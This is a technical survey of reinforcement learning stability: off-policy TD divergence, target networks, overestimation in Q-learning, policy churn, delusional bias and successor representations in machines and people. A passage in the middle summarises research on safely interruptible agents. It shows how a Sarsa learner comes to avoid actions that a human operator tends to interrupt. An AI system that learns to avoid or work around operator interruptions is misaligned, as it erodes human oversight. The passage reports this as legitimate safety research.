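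The proofs usually assume that v learns much faster than w, so that v can be treated as having converged when analyzing w. Many also assume independent samples or force the weights to stay within bounds. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs neither for the version above combined with eligibility traces, a running record of recently visited features that implements TD(λ). Its main step is to bound v by the largest value w has reached so far, whereas most earlier proofs tried to use w's current value. This is the first proof that this off-policy method converges with probability 1, and it covers only linear features.

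Slow learning has mattered more in practice than gaps in the theory, and nearly all deep reinforcement learning still uses semi-gradients. In *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to make gradient methods learn as fast as semi-gradient ones. Their agent starts from a fixed value function and learns a chain of others, usually five, training each to equal the Bellman operator applied to the one before. The gradient also flows through the targets, so each function is updated both to match its own target and to be an easier target for the next.

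On Baird's example, the semi-gradient version of the chain diverged and the gradient version converged. The same happened on the spiral that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy designed to make on-policy learning diverge. But when Vincent and colleagues reversed the direction of the spiral, the semi-gradient methods were faster, because the Bellman operator then moved the estimates inwards and the extra gradient term only slowed them.

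In ten Atari games, with five runs of each, the new method's area under the learning curve was 20% above DQN's. An older gradient TD method reached 70% of DQN's. Against a stronger version of DQN, the new method's lead shrank to 5%. The lead was much larger when agents learned from a fixed data set, where the new method doubled the score of a standard semi-gradient algorithm. It also grew when the agent trained more often on each new transition. When training steps were rare, all the methods did about equally well. This fits the theory reasonably well, since bootstrapping errors are least likely to be corrected when agents reuse old data heavily. Ten games is still too little evidence to replace a method that practitioners have favoured for thirty years.

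### Target networks

DQN used a method that needs less computation. It kept a second copy of its network, the target network, computed all targets from that copy, and refreshed the copy only at intervals. Between refreshes the targets are constant, so the semi-gradient update is the full gradient of an ordinary regression loss.

This does not remove the feedback. In the two-state example, if θ is the copied weight and the agent updates only the entry state, w moves towards 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ and stops. The next refresh sets θ to that value, which makes the target 1.8 times larger. With a refresh every hundred updates, w still grows without limit, but it takes about 1,300 updates to pass 2,200 instead of a hundred.

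Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for a modified version with linear features and off-policy data. The copy follows the main weights by small steps, which must become negligible compared with the main weights' own steps. Two projections cap the size of the weights entering the copy and of the copy itself. The main update also includes a penalty, −ηw, that pulls the weights towards zero:

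w ← w + α[(R + γθ·φ(S′) − w·φ(S))φ(S) − ηw]

The penalty is essential in the two-state example, where the regression now settles at 1.8θ/(1 + η). This is smaller than θ only if η is above 0.8. The theorem also requires the features to be small relative to the penalty. Designers can rescale the features to meet this condition, but smaller features require larger weights to express the same values, so the penalty then affects the values more strongly.

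The penalty changes the fixed point. Take the looping state with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, whose true value is 10. With a feature of 1, the penalised update settles at 1/(0.1 + η), which is about 1.1 when η is 0.8. A penalty this heavy makes the update stable but leaves the estimate far below the true value. Zhang and colleagues can, however, bound the error of the limit. They cite a counterexample by Kolter (2011) in which the ordinary off-policy TD fixed point is arbitrarily far from the true values, so converging to that point does not guarantee an accurate estimate either.

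### Longer targets

The multi-step targets that TD(λ) averages can also be used one at a time. With n actual rewards, the target is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The estimate now has a weight of γⁿ instead of γ. In the two-state example, the entry state's target becomes γⁿ × 2w, and w shrinks once γⁿ is below one half. That takes at least seven steps at γ = 0.9 and sixty-nine at γ = 0.99.

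Longer targets also help when learning does not diverge, because they limit how much small errors build up from one estimate to the next. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) notes that the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) for targets that span h steps, and with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step targets. At γ = 0.99, ten-step targets reduce that factor from 100 to about 10.5.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether such accumulation happens in practice. Their simplest task is a combination lock, a line of between 256 and 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered the whole lock evenly, so missing experience could not explain a failure. They trained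 one DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, which need 64 times fewer links to carry information from the end of the lock to the beginning.

The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones. This gap grew with distance from the end, and the network's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. Small disagreements between neighbouring estimates had probably added up along the lock.

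Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging many cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The fixed data sets held up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did not change these results. Switching one of the methods to n-step targets, with the same network and training objective, improved it substantially on many tasks.

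The robot results are weaker evidence about bootstrapping than the lock results. One of the four methods was plain imitation, which learns no values. On the hardest cube task, imitation started to work once it first chose a subgoal and then the actions to reach it, so part of the difficulty with long tasks lies in representing the policy. SHARSA, a new method from Park and colleagues that shortened both the chain of values and the policy, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

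Longer targets also have drawbacks. The rewards in an n-step target come from whatever the data-collecting policy did over those n steps. If the agent is evaluating a different policy, it must either reweight them, which multiplies the variance, or accept a bias. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour was close to optimal over short stretches. Longer targets can do worse even with on-policy data. When Sutton and Barto trained an agent to drive an underpowered car up a hill, four-step targets did better than one-step or sixteen-step targets.

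A related method learns the value of a whole sequence of actions. This removes the mismatch in the first h steps, but it assumes that the agent will carry out the sequence without reacting to what happens along the way. In a gridworld with noise added to the targets, Song and colleagues found that one-step values were worst far from the goal, while sequence values spread quickly but stayed wrong at some states in between. They combined the two by training a one-step estimate with a penalty for differing from the sequence estimate, and the penalty was heavier when the one-step estimate was the lower of the two. The combination had lower error than either alone and often did better on long robot tasks.

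### Estimates that never train on themselves

Fixed-horizon TD removes the loop altogether. The agent learns a separate estimate Vʰ of the reward over the next h steps, for every h from 1 up to some limit H:

Vʰ(S) ← Vʰ(S) + α[R + γVʰ⁻¹(S′) − Vʰ(S)]

V⁰ is zero by definition, so V¹ learns from actual rewards, V² learns from V¹, and so on. Sutton described this procedure in 1988 but did not test it, because the computation grows with H. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) revived the procedure and proved that it converges off-policy. The proof for linear Q-learning assumes that the shorter horizons are closer to their limits than the longer ones. The proof for neural networks assumes that the network can fit each target closely enough.

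Estimates that eventually converge can still become very large first. In the two-state example, suppose each horizon has its own weight, all the weights start at 1, and again only the entry state is updated. The weight for h = 1 has a target of 0, so it starts falling immediately. But the weight for h = 100 grows by 8% an update for its first 99 updates, as w did under ordinary TD learning, because the correction has not yet reached it. It climbs to around 10²⁴ before falling towards zero. An agent that used these estimates during training would do little better than one whose estimates diverged.

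The method also ignores rewards after step H. If rewards are at most 1 in size, this causes an error of at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 horizons, each with its own value function. Multi-step targets reduce the number of value functions needed. For example, with H = 100 and ten-step targets, the agent needs ten instead of a hundred. This saving is mostly lost when the agent is also choosing its actions, because the best action can differ between horizons and the agent needs to know the best action for each. Sharing weights between horizons also saves memory, but it lets an update for one horizon change another horizon's target, and the simple argument for stability only works if that doesn't happen.

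Cutting off the future can also change which policy looks best. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no algorithm can undo this if it learns only from segments of a fixed length H. In one of their examples, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of H + 1 steps and a patient action gives 0, but choosing the greedy action even once brings a penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 20, always being greedy earns 11 within the window and −9 overall, while always being patient earns 0. In another example, the first action determines whether a run ends with a reward of 1 or 0, but every segment the learner sees starts after that action and stops before the reward. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so the learner cannot tell which was better, even with infinite data.

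Nidadala and Guthi count n-step targets among the methods at risk, but that seems too broad. An n-step target ends in an estimate, which can carry a late penalty back through the chain if the state records whether the agent has been greedy and the data include the end of the run. Fixed-horizon TD cannot account for rewards beyond H in this way. With H = 10, an agent using it would choose the greedy action at the start and learn of the penalty only when it was too late to avoid it.

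## Drift when the same estimates choose the actions

Most agents use the values they learn to choose actions, so any change in the estimates can change the policy. A change in policy then changes both the data the agent collects and the values its estimates should match.

Q-learning is the standard example. It learns action values with the update

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

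The target includes the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. If each estimate has its own entry in a table, the step sizes are suitable, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge to the values of the best possible policy. They can be badly wrong for a long time before that, and if they share weights, they may never reach those values.

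### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. This overestimate, called maximisation bias, arises because the highest estimate usually has a positive error.

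Bootstrapping makes this overestimation worse. Suppose all ten actions lead back to the same state with no reward, so every true value is 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let fresh noise of the same size disturb the estimates at every backup. If the estimates average b, the next target averages 0.9(b + 1.54), where 1.54 is the bias of a single maximum. The estimates stop drifting upward when b equals that target, at about 13.85, or nine times the bias of a single maximum.

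*ADDQ* (2025) points out that a uniform bias does no harm, because adding the same constant to every estimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Differences in bias are harmful because they can change the ranking. If one door leads to a single action worth exactly 1 and another leads to the ten worthless actions, the second door looks better because its estimated value is 1.54.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how long such errors can last. Its simulated roulette player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for a payoff of zero. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. With γ = 0.95 and a step size of 1/n at the nth update, Q-learning still valued every bet at more than $22.60 after updating each action 100,000 times. Step sizes that shrank more slowly brought this down to about $9.60.

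With these step sizes, Q-learning would eventually learn the correct values of the bets, but extremely slowly. If the estimates for all the bets are off by the same amount, the target contains 95% of that error, so the nth update removes only 0.05/n of it. Even with no new bias, an error present after 1,000 updates would still be about four-fifths as large after 100,000.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and toss a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If it is Q₁, the agent finds the action a* that Q₁ rates highest in the next state, but takes the value of that action from Q₂:

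Q₁(S, A) ← Q₁(S, A) + α[R + γQ₂(S′, a*) − Q₁(S, A)]

The update for Q₂ swaps the roles of the two tables. Because they learn from separate experiences, an overestimate in Q₁ does not make an overestimate in Q₂ any more likely. In the example with ten worthless actions, Q₂'s estimate for the chosen action averages 0, so the bias disappears.

When the actions differ in value, the target can be too low instead. Take two actions worth 1 and 0, again with unit normal noise. Q₁ rates the wrong one higher about 24% of the time, so Q₂'s estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1, while the maximum of a single table would average 1.20. Both errors shrink to zero as the noise does, and van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. On the roulette task, double Q-learning got close to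 the right values far sooner than Q-learning, with no significant underestimation.

Double DQN, the usual version for neural networks, uses only part of this idea. It chooses the action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network, which is an older copy and so shares many of the same errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of action values on different batches of experience, using each set to compute the other's targets. Their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. Both sets came from one network with shared inner layers, so their errors were still not fully independent.

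### Low estimates that nobody tests

An agent that underrates an action can stop trying it and never correct the estimate. The can-collecting robot did this after two failed searches with α at 0.5. A greedy robot, which always takes the action with the higher estimate, will eventually do this.

A successful search moves the estimate halfway to 4, so the estimate never reaches 4. Two failures in a row therefore always bring it below 1, the value of leaving. Half of all searches fail, so two failures in a row are certain to happen eventually, on average within six searches.

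The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. If ε is 0.1, the robot with the low estimate still searches on one run in twenty. Half of those searches succeed, and a single success lifts the estimate above 2, so the robot returns to searching after about forty runs on average. A smaller step size would also help, because it would then take more than two failures to mislead the robot.

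### Planning for what the agent will do, or for the best it could do

An agent that explores will sometimes take actions that it considers bad. Q-learning's value estimates don't account for this, because its target uses the highest-rated next action. Sarsa, a close relative, accounts for it by using the action A′ that the agent actually takes next, so its target is R + γQ(S′, A′). (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Expected Sarsa, a variant, averages over the next actions that a given policy might take. Nagarajan and colleagues describe Q-learning as the special case in which that policy always takes the highest-rated action.

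Sarsa's values therefore reflect the effects of the agent's future mistakes, although the agent has no explicit model of its policy. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the difference with a cliff-walking task. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Each step gives a reward of −1. The ten squares between the corners are a cliff, and stepping onto any of them gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

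The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares on the edge, or about 22% per crossing. The Q-learning agent learned this route and kept falling off. The Sarsa agent learned a longer route further from the cliff and earned more during training, because its value estimates accounted for continued exploration. Q-learning's estimates were correct only for an agent that would stop exploring. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both methods end up on the shortest route.

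Ignoring the agent's actual behaviour can also be an advantage. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong considered agents whose actions a human operator sometimes overrides, and asked whether such agents would still learn the policy that is best without interruptions. In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but a person has to bring the robot in when it rains.

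Suppose fetching outside is worth 1 and sorting indoors is worth 0.6, but on half of the trips outside the operator calls the robot back in and it earns 0. Sarsa's target for going outside averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning's target uses the best action available outside, which is worth 1, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that tabular Q-learning still finds the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided the interruptions leave it enough experience of every action. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but a small change to its target fixes this.

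The result depends on recording the interruption as a different action. If the robot's data showed that it chose to fetch a box and then ended up indoors with no reward, Q-learning would lower its estimate for fetching as well.

### Policies that keep changing

With shared weights, an agent's experience of one policy also changes its estimates for states that only another policy would reach. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example. From the starting state, going left leads through B and then D, and going right leads through C and then E. The features force B and E to share one estimate, and C and D to share another. The first move earns no reward, so the agent chooses a direction by comparing the estimates for B and C. It repeatedly evaluates its current policy and then picks the direction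 with the higher estimate.

Going right is always worth 2 and going left is always worth 0. Only the order of the later rewards differs between their three examples, and so do the values of the states along the way:

| Outcome | B (left) | D (left) | C (right) | E (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy oscillates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Either policy can persist | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| The worse policy always wins | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

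In the oscillating case, an agent that goes left correctly learns 0 for B and 1 for D. But C shares D's estimate, so going right appears to be worth 1, and the agent switches. It then correctly learns 2 for C and 3 for E. But B shares E's estimate, so going left appears to be worth 3, and the agent switches back. The cycle repeats forever.

In the middle row, an agent that goes left learns −1 for D and so also estimates C at −1. It never goes right, so it never learns that C is worth 2. An agent that starts by going right never switches either. In the last row, going right leads the agent to estimate B at 3, so it switches to the left. There it estimates C at −1 and never switches back.

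These failures can occur without noise or bootstrapping. Young and Sutton let the agent learn from full returns, and its estimates are exactly right for every state it visits. The errors are all in states it does not visit but whose estimates it uses to choose its policy. So the longer targets and corrected gradients that stabilise evaluation would not help here. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa can oscillate, and in 2001 he showed that its weights still stay within a bounded region. Bounded weights do not guarantee a good policy, since in Young and Sutton's last example the weights stay bounded and the agent still settles on the worst policy.

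In deep networks, the highest-rated action changes much faster than these examples suggest. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks before and after a single update, using states from the agents' recorded experience. In a Double DQN agent playing Atari games, one update changed the highest-rated action in about 9% of states. At that rate, the ten million updates in a full training run would change the highest-rated action in each state about a million times. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the highest-rated action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

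Most of these changes cannot be improvements. In *Pong*, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after its play had stopped improving. Feedback from the estimates is not the main cause, because churn stayed high both when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network to leave a linear learner. The most likely explanation is that deep networks spread each noisy update across many states.

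When the agent acts on its changing estimates, churn affects what it learns, and some of the effect is useful. Agents often did well with no random actions, because their changing preferences gave them varied experience. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and also made the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing that copy about every thousand updates kept most of the benefit, so the agents had far more churn than they needed. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) examines a harmful cycle in which unintended changes in the values alter the policy, the altered policy changes the values again, and both changes bias later updates.

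### Values that no available policy could earn

Shared weights also limit which policies an agent can follow. The weights might allow it to turn left at one junction or right at the next, but not to do both. Q-learning's target takes the best action in each next state separately, so it can combine choices that no single setting of the weights would produce. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call the resulting error delusional bias.

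The example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state, the agent can continue or stop. Continuing moves it to the next state or, from state 4, ends the run with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the run with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and a 10% chance of jumping to state 4. An agent that always continued would get a total reward of 2.

The features rule this out. There are two weights, w and u, and the estimates are:

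| State | Going on | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w | u |
| 2 | 0.8w | 0 |
| 3 | −w | 0 |
| 4 | −w | u |

The agent needs a positive w to go on in state 2 but a negative w to go on in state 3. The best policy it can follow is to stop in state 1 and go on if it lands in state 4. The weights w = −2 and u = 0.5 produce this policy, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning does not find this policy. The reward in state 4 pushes w down, which also raises the estimate for going on in state 3. The target for going on in state 2 is then high, and fitting it pushes w back up. But the target was high only because w was negative, so raising w lowers the target again. When half of the agent's actions are random, the opposing updates settle at about w = −0.235 and u = 0.279. In state 4, going on is then rated at 0.235 and stopping at 0.279, so the agent stops there and gives up the reward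 of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3.

The error does not come from noise, so neither more data nor double Q-learning would correct it. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.5 if it leaves out the inconsistent updates. Their general remedy stores several values for each action, along with the later choices that each value depends on, and discards any value whose choices no available policy could make together. They prove that this method finds the best available policy when the values themselves are stored in a table.

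In small grid worlds with random features, ordinary methods produced policies with zero value in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible value. But checking whether a set of choices is possible, which is easy with linear features, is NP-hard for deep networks.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for deep networks that needs less computation. It adds a penalty when the network rates other actions above the ones that its earlier targets relied on. This improved scores in a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a large margin, and the paper took this as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. The evidence is indirect, because the penalty also discourages the network from changing its preferred actions, and some of the gain may have come from having fewer such changes.

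### Bounded estimates can still be wrong

Q-learning's targets follow the greedy policy while its data include exploratory actions, so it learns off-policy. With shared weights, it has all three parts of the deadly triad. Recent proofs show that with linear features its weights stay bounded if the agent explores in a suitable way, although researchers long believed they could grow without limit.

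Sean Meyn developed such a rule in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023). With small probability ε, the agent acts at random. Otherwise it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s, a)), where κ controls how strongly it favours high estimates. Once the overall size of the weights, ‖w‖, exceeds 1, κ equals κ₀/‖w‖, where κ₀ is a constant, so doubling all the weights doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

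If κ₀ is large and ε is small, the agent nearly always takes actions with ratings close to the highest. Its data then come from almost the same policy used to compute its targets, so the argument for on-policy learning nearly applies. The average update reduces the weights when they are large, but need not move them towards any particular point when they are small.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, credit a 2024 paper by Meyn with the first proof that the weights eventually stay below a fixed bound. They add a rate at which the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level, and their result requires no target network, penalties or other change to the algorithm. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results for the same kind of exploration. Liu and colleagues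 also prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values under a similar rule, but with linear features they show only that the weights reach a bounded region.

That region can contain more than one stopping point, even when the weights can represent the true values exactly. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Its two features are the correct action values and the action values for a different set of costs. Putting all the weight on the correct feature solves the problem, but Q-learning also has a stable stopping point with nearly all the weight on the other feature. In 500 runs from a starting point chosen to lie between these two solutions, about half went to each.

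The wrong solution persists for the same reason as the robot's low estimate for searching. The two sets of costs agree for every action the agent's policy takes, so the agent's estimates for those actions are correct. In one state, the agent estimates that the other action costs 8.57. The true cost is 5.10 if the agent then continues with its policy, and 2.92 if it acts optimally. The policy's action there costs 6.56, so the agent should switch, but it tries the alternative too rarely for the evidence to correct its estimate.

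With completely random exploration, the wrong solution disappears in this example and Q-learning finds the correct values. But Mehta and Meyn also give a single-weight example where a fixed exploration policy can make the weight diverge or leave no stopping point. Baird's residual-gradient update does not avoid the problem of two solutions either. Mehta and Meyn recommend running the algorithm several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best.

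The maximum in Q-learning's target makes the update switch between linear rules as the preferred actions change. In *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lee and Lim (2026) proved that if errors shrink in the long run under every sequence of these rules, the average update has exactly one fixed point and converges to it. They assume a fixed sampling distribution, so the result does not cover an agent whose changing policy also changes its data.

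Even a unique solution can produce a bad policy. Lim and Lee (2025) show this with several small examples in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*. One example has a single state, two actions and ε-greedy exploration. When ε is below about 0.1, Q-learning converges to the only solution, whose greedy action is the worse one. More exploration creates another solution whose greedy action is the better one, but Q-learning cannot converge to it because the average update pushes the weight away.

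## Successor representations, or predicting one's own future states

A value estimate combines predictions of where the agent will go and how much reward it will find there. If a reward changes, an agent that has stored only the combined estimate must relearn it, even though it still follows the same route. Dayan (1993) showed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* how TD methods can learn the prediction about states separately. The resulting successor representation records, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state.

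### Counting visits

Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, so that P(s, j) is the chance of moving from s to j in one step. The entries of P² are then the chances of being in j after two steps, and so on. Adding up all future visits, each discounted by how far off it is, gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The identity matrix I counts the present visit. Multiplying the series by γP gives the same series without its first term, so M − γPM = I, and therefore

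M = (I − γP)⁻¹

(Some authors start counting at the next state, which changes the formula slightly.) The same step also gives a recursion, M = I + γPM. The visits expected from a state are the present one plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. An agent that doesn't know P can learn M from single transitions by applying this update for every state j:

M(S, j) ← M(S, j) + α[1(S = j) + γM(S′, j) − M(S, j)]

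Here 1(S = j) is 1 if the agent is in state j and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary TD learning with a "reward" of 1 for being in state j. If the policy is fixed, each column of M is the value function for one such reward, so the contraction argument for tables also applies to M.

To get values from M, let r(s) be the expected reward on leaving state s. The Bellman equation is V = r + γPV, which rearranges to (I − γP)V = r, and so

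V = Mr

For the looping state with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, M is 10 and the value is 10 × 1 = 10, as before. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) notes the practical advantage that if either the rewards or the visits change, the agent can relearn that part and keep the other.

### A reward that the old habit misses

Suppose an agent starts in a hall and can go left or right. Each way leads to a room where the run ends. The agent always goes left, and γ is 0.9, so M is:

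| Starting from | Hall | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives none, the hall has a value of 0.9. When the left room's reward rises to 5, the agent only has to change one entry of r, and the hall's value immediately becomes 4.5. An agent with a table of values would have to learn the left room's new value, then walk there from the hall again to update the hall's value.

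Now the left room's reward goes back to 1, and the right room gets a reward of 10. Even if someone shows the agent the new reward, the hall's value under M is 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 0.9. The new reward has no effect because M reflects the agent's habit of never going right. The value of 0.9 is correct if the agent keeps this habit, but going right would be worth 9.

In the hall, the agent can find the better option by comparing the two rooms, since M gives the right room a value of 10. Before entering the hall, however, the agent would accept an offer of 2 to stay out, because it expects only 0.9 from going in. M will change only as the agent walks from the hall to the right room. With a step size of 0.5, three trips raise the entry for the right room from 0 to 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.79.

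A change in the layout causes a similar problem. If the left room led to a third room and a builder then rerouted its exit, the hall's row would still predict visits to the third room until the agent started from the hall again.

### How people respond to the same changes

Psychologists can test whether people use something like M by changing the later part of a task and then asking about the first choice. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the simplest version, in which participants see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Either swap reverses which starting image is better, and participants say which one they now prefer.

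Someone who plans step by step should adjust to both the new rewards and the new transitions, someone who has stored only values should adjust to neither, and someone using M should adjust only to the new rewards. In an experiment of this kind, 58 people adjusted to both changes, but more to the new rewards. M alone cannot explain why they adjusted to the new transitions at all. A mixture of M and step-by-step planning fits the results better.

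*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer version, run online with 520 people. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or drinks in a virtual bar, each with ten states and four possible paths. They had 24 trials to learn the best path, then nine trials that began partway along and revealed a change. In the five test trials that followed, they started from the beginning again and received no feedback.

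Participants adjusted much better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, with odds of success about 25 times higher. The experiment also added a large reward to a state that a sensible policy would rarely have visited, like the reward of 10 in the right room. If people had stored an M for their own policy, they should have missed this reward, but they adjusted to it about as well as to a reward on a familiar path. But in an earlier experiment with 88 people, changes of this kind were about as hard as changed transitions.

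Musial and colleagues suggest that their participants had stored the visits expected under a random policy. In the hall example, the hall's row would then be 1, 0.45 and 0.45. With rewards of 1 and 10, the hall would be worth 4.95, and the agent would refuse the offer of 2. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the first four trials sent participants down each path once. However, someone who plans step by step but learns about rewards faster than transitions would show much the same pattern. The random-policy account fitted the choices somewhat better, but Musial and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. They had also expected heavy drinkers to rely more on M, but found no such difference.

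People could also store expected visits for several policies. An agent with one M for going left and another for going right could value the hall at 0.9 and 9 respectively, and use the higher value. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* reports similar behaviour in people, who faced new tasks by reusing policies that had worked before and choosing among them according to the new rewards. They did well, though less well than with full planning.

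### When people rely on M

These experiments test each change only a few times, so they show little about how a person's strategy shifts. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, measured these shifts over 200 rounds with 100 people. In each round, a participant chose one of two islands and then one of two boats there, which might hold treasure. Between choices, a random boat came to the participant's home island and showed whether it had treasure, so participants learned about a boat without having chosen its island.

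How that news affects the next choice of island depends on the strategy. A planner assumes it will take the better boat, so news about one boat matters mainly when the other has recently failed to give a reward. For someone using M, the news matters if they took that boat on their last visit to the island. Kahn and Daw found both effects, which together accounted for all of the news's influence.

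The chances of treasure also changed in two ways. At the start, the second boat was better on both islands, with a chance of 0.85 on island A and 0.675 on island B. Some changes swapped these two figures, so B became the better island but the second boat was still the right choice on each. Others reversed which boat was better. In one case, the chances for the first and second boats became 0.675 and 0.325 on island A, and 0.85 and 0.15 on island B. A person who expected to keep taking the second boat would compare 0.325 with 0.15 and choose A, although the best option was the first boat on B.

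Kahn and Daw estimated how much weight each person gave to M relative to planning. The average was 0.60 after changes that left the old choice of boat valid and 0.34 after changes that overturned it. The estimated weight was lower after the second kind of change for 93 of the 100 participants, though these estimates are not fully independent because the statistical model pulls each one towards the group average. People seem to rely less on predictions of their own behaviour when that behaviour is about to change.

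A single calculation can cover the range between M and full planning. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method, in which the agent earns rewards but receives a penalty, scaled by a factor λ, for departing from a default policy. With this penalty, the best values are the solution of a set of linear equations. Suppose the default policy in the hall goes right 1% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 10, and there is no discount. Always going right then incurs a penalty of λ × ln 100, or about 4.6λ. The value of the hall is 9.5 when λ is 0.1 and 5.4 when λ is 1. When λ is 10, the penalty for always going right outweighs the extra reward, and the value is 1.14, close to the 1.09 that the default policy earns. The default policy must give every action a nonzero probability, because the penalty for an action with probability zero would be infinite.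 When Kahn and Daw fitted this model to their data, λ fell after the changes that reversed the earlier choice of boat.

How people learn such predictions is less clear. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, analysed reaction times from 535 people who each responded to a sequence of 1,500 stimuli. People responded faster to stimuli they expected, so their predictions could be inferred from their reaction times. How recently a stimulus had appeared explained reaction times better than M did, but adding M improved the fit. The best estimates of λ, here the parameter of TD(λ), were between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that people learned mostly from the states that followed, and less by bootstrapping from their own later predictions.

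### Features that predict their own next values

M needs an entry for every pair of states, which is too many for most tasks. Many deep learning agents instead learn a short list of features for each state, trained so that the current features predict the next ones. Unlike the entries of M, these features have no fixed meaning, because the network that makes the prediction also determines the features it has to predict.

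Take one feature f and a multiplier p, so that the prediction for the next state is p × f(S) and the error is

e = p × f(S) − f(S′)

If f is 7 in every state and p is 1, the error is always zero, but the feature carries no information about where the agent is. Samuel had the same worry about counting the squares on a checkerboard, since that number never changes. The term 1(S = j) in the update for M rules out such solutions, as rewards do when learning values. In the error for f and p, only the order of the states comes from outside the learner.

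Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, asked why practical methods nevertheless learn useful features. They found that the features don't collapse if the predictor is always the best one for the current features and the features follow a semi-gradient update, which treats f(S′) as a constant.

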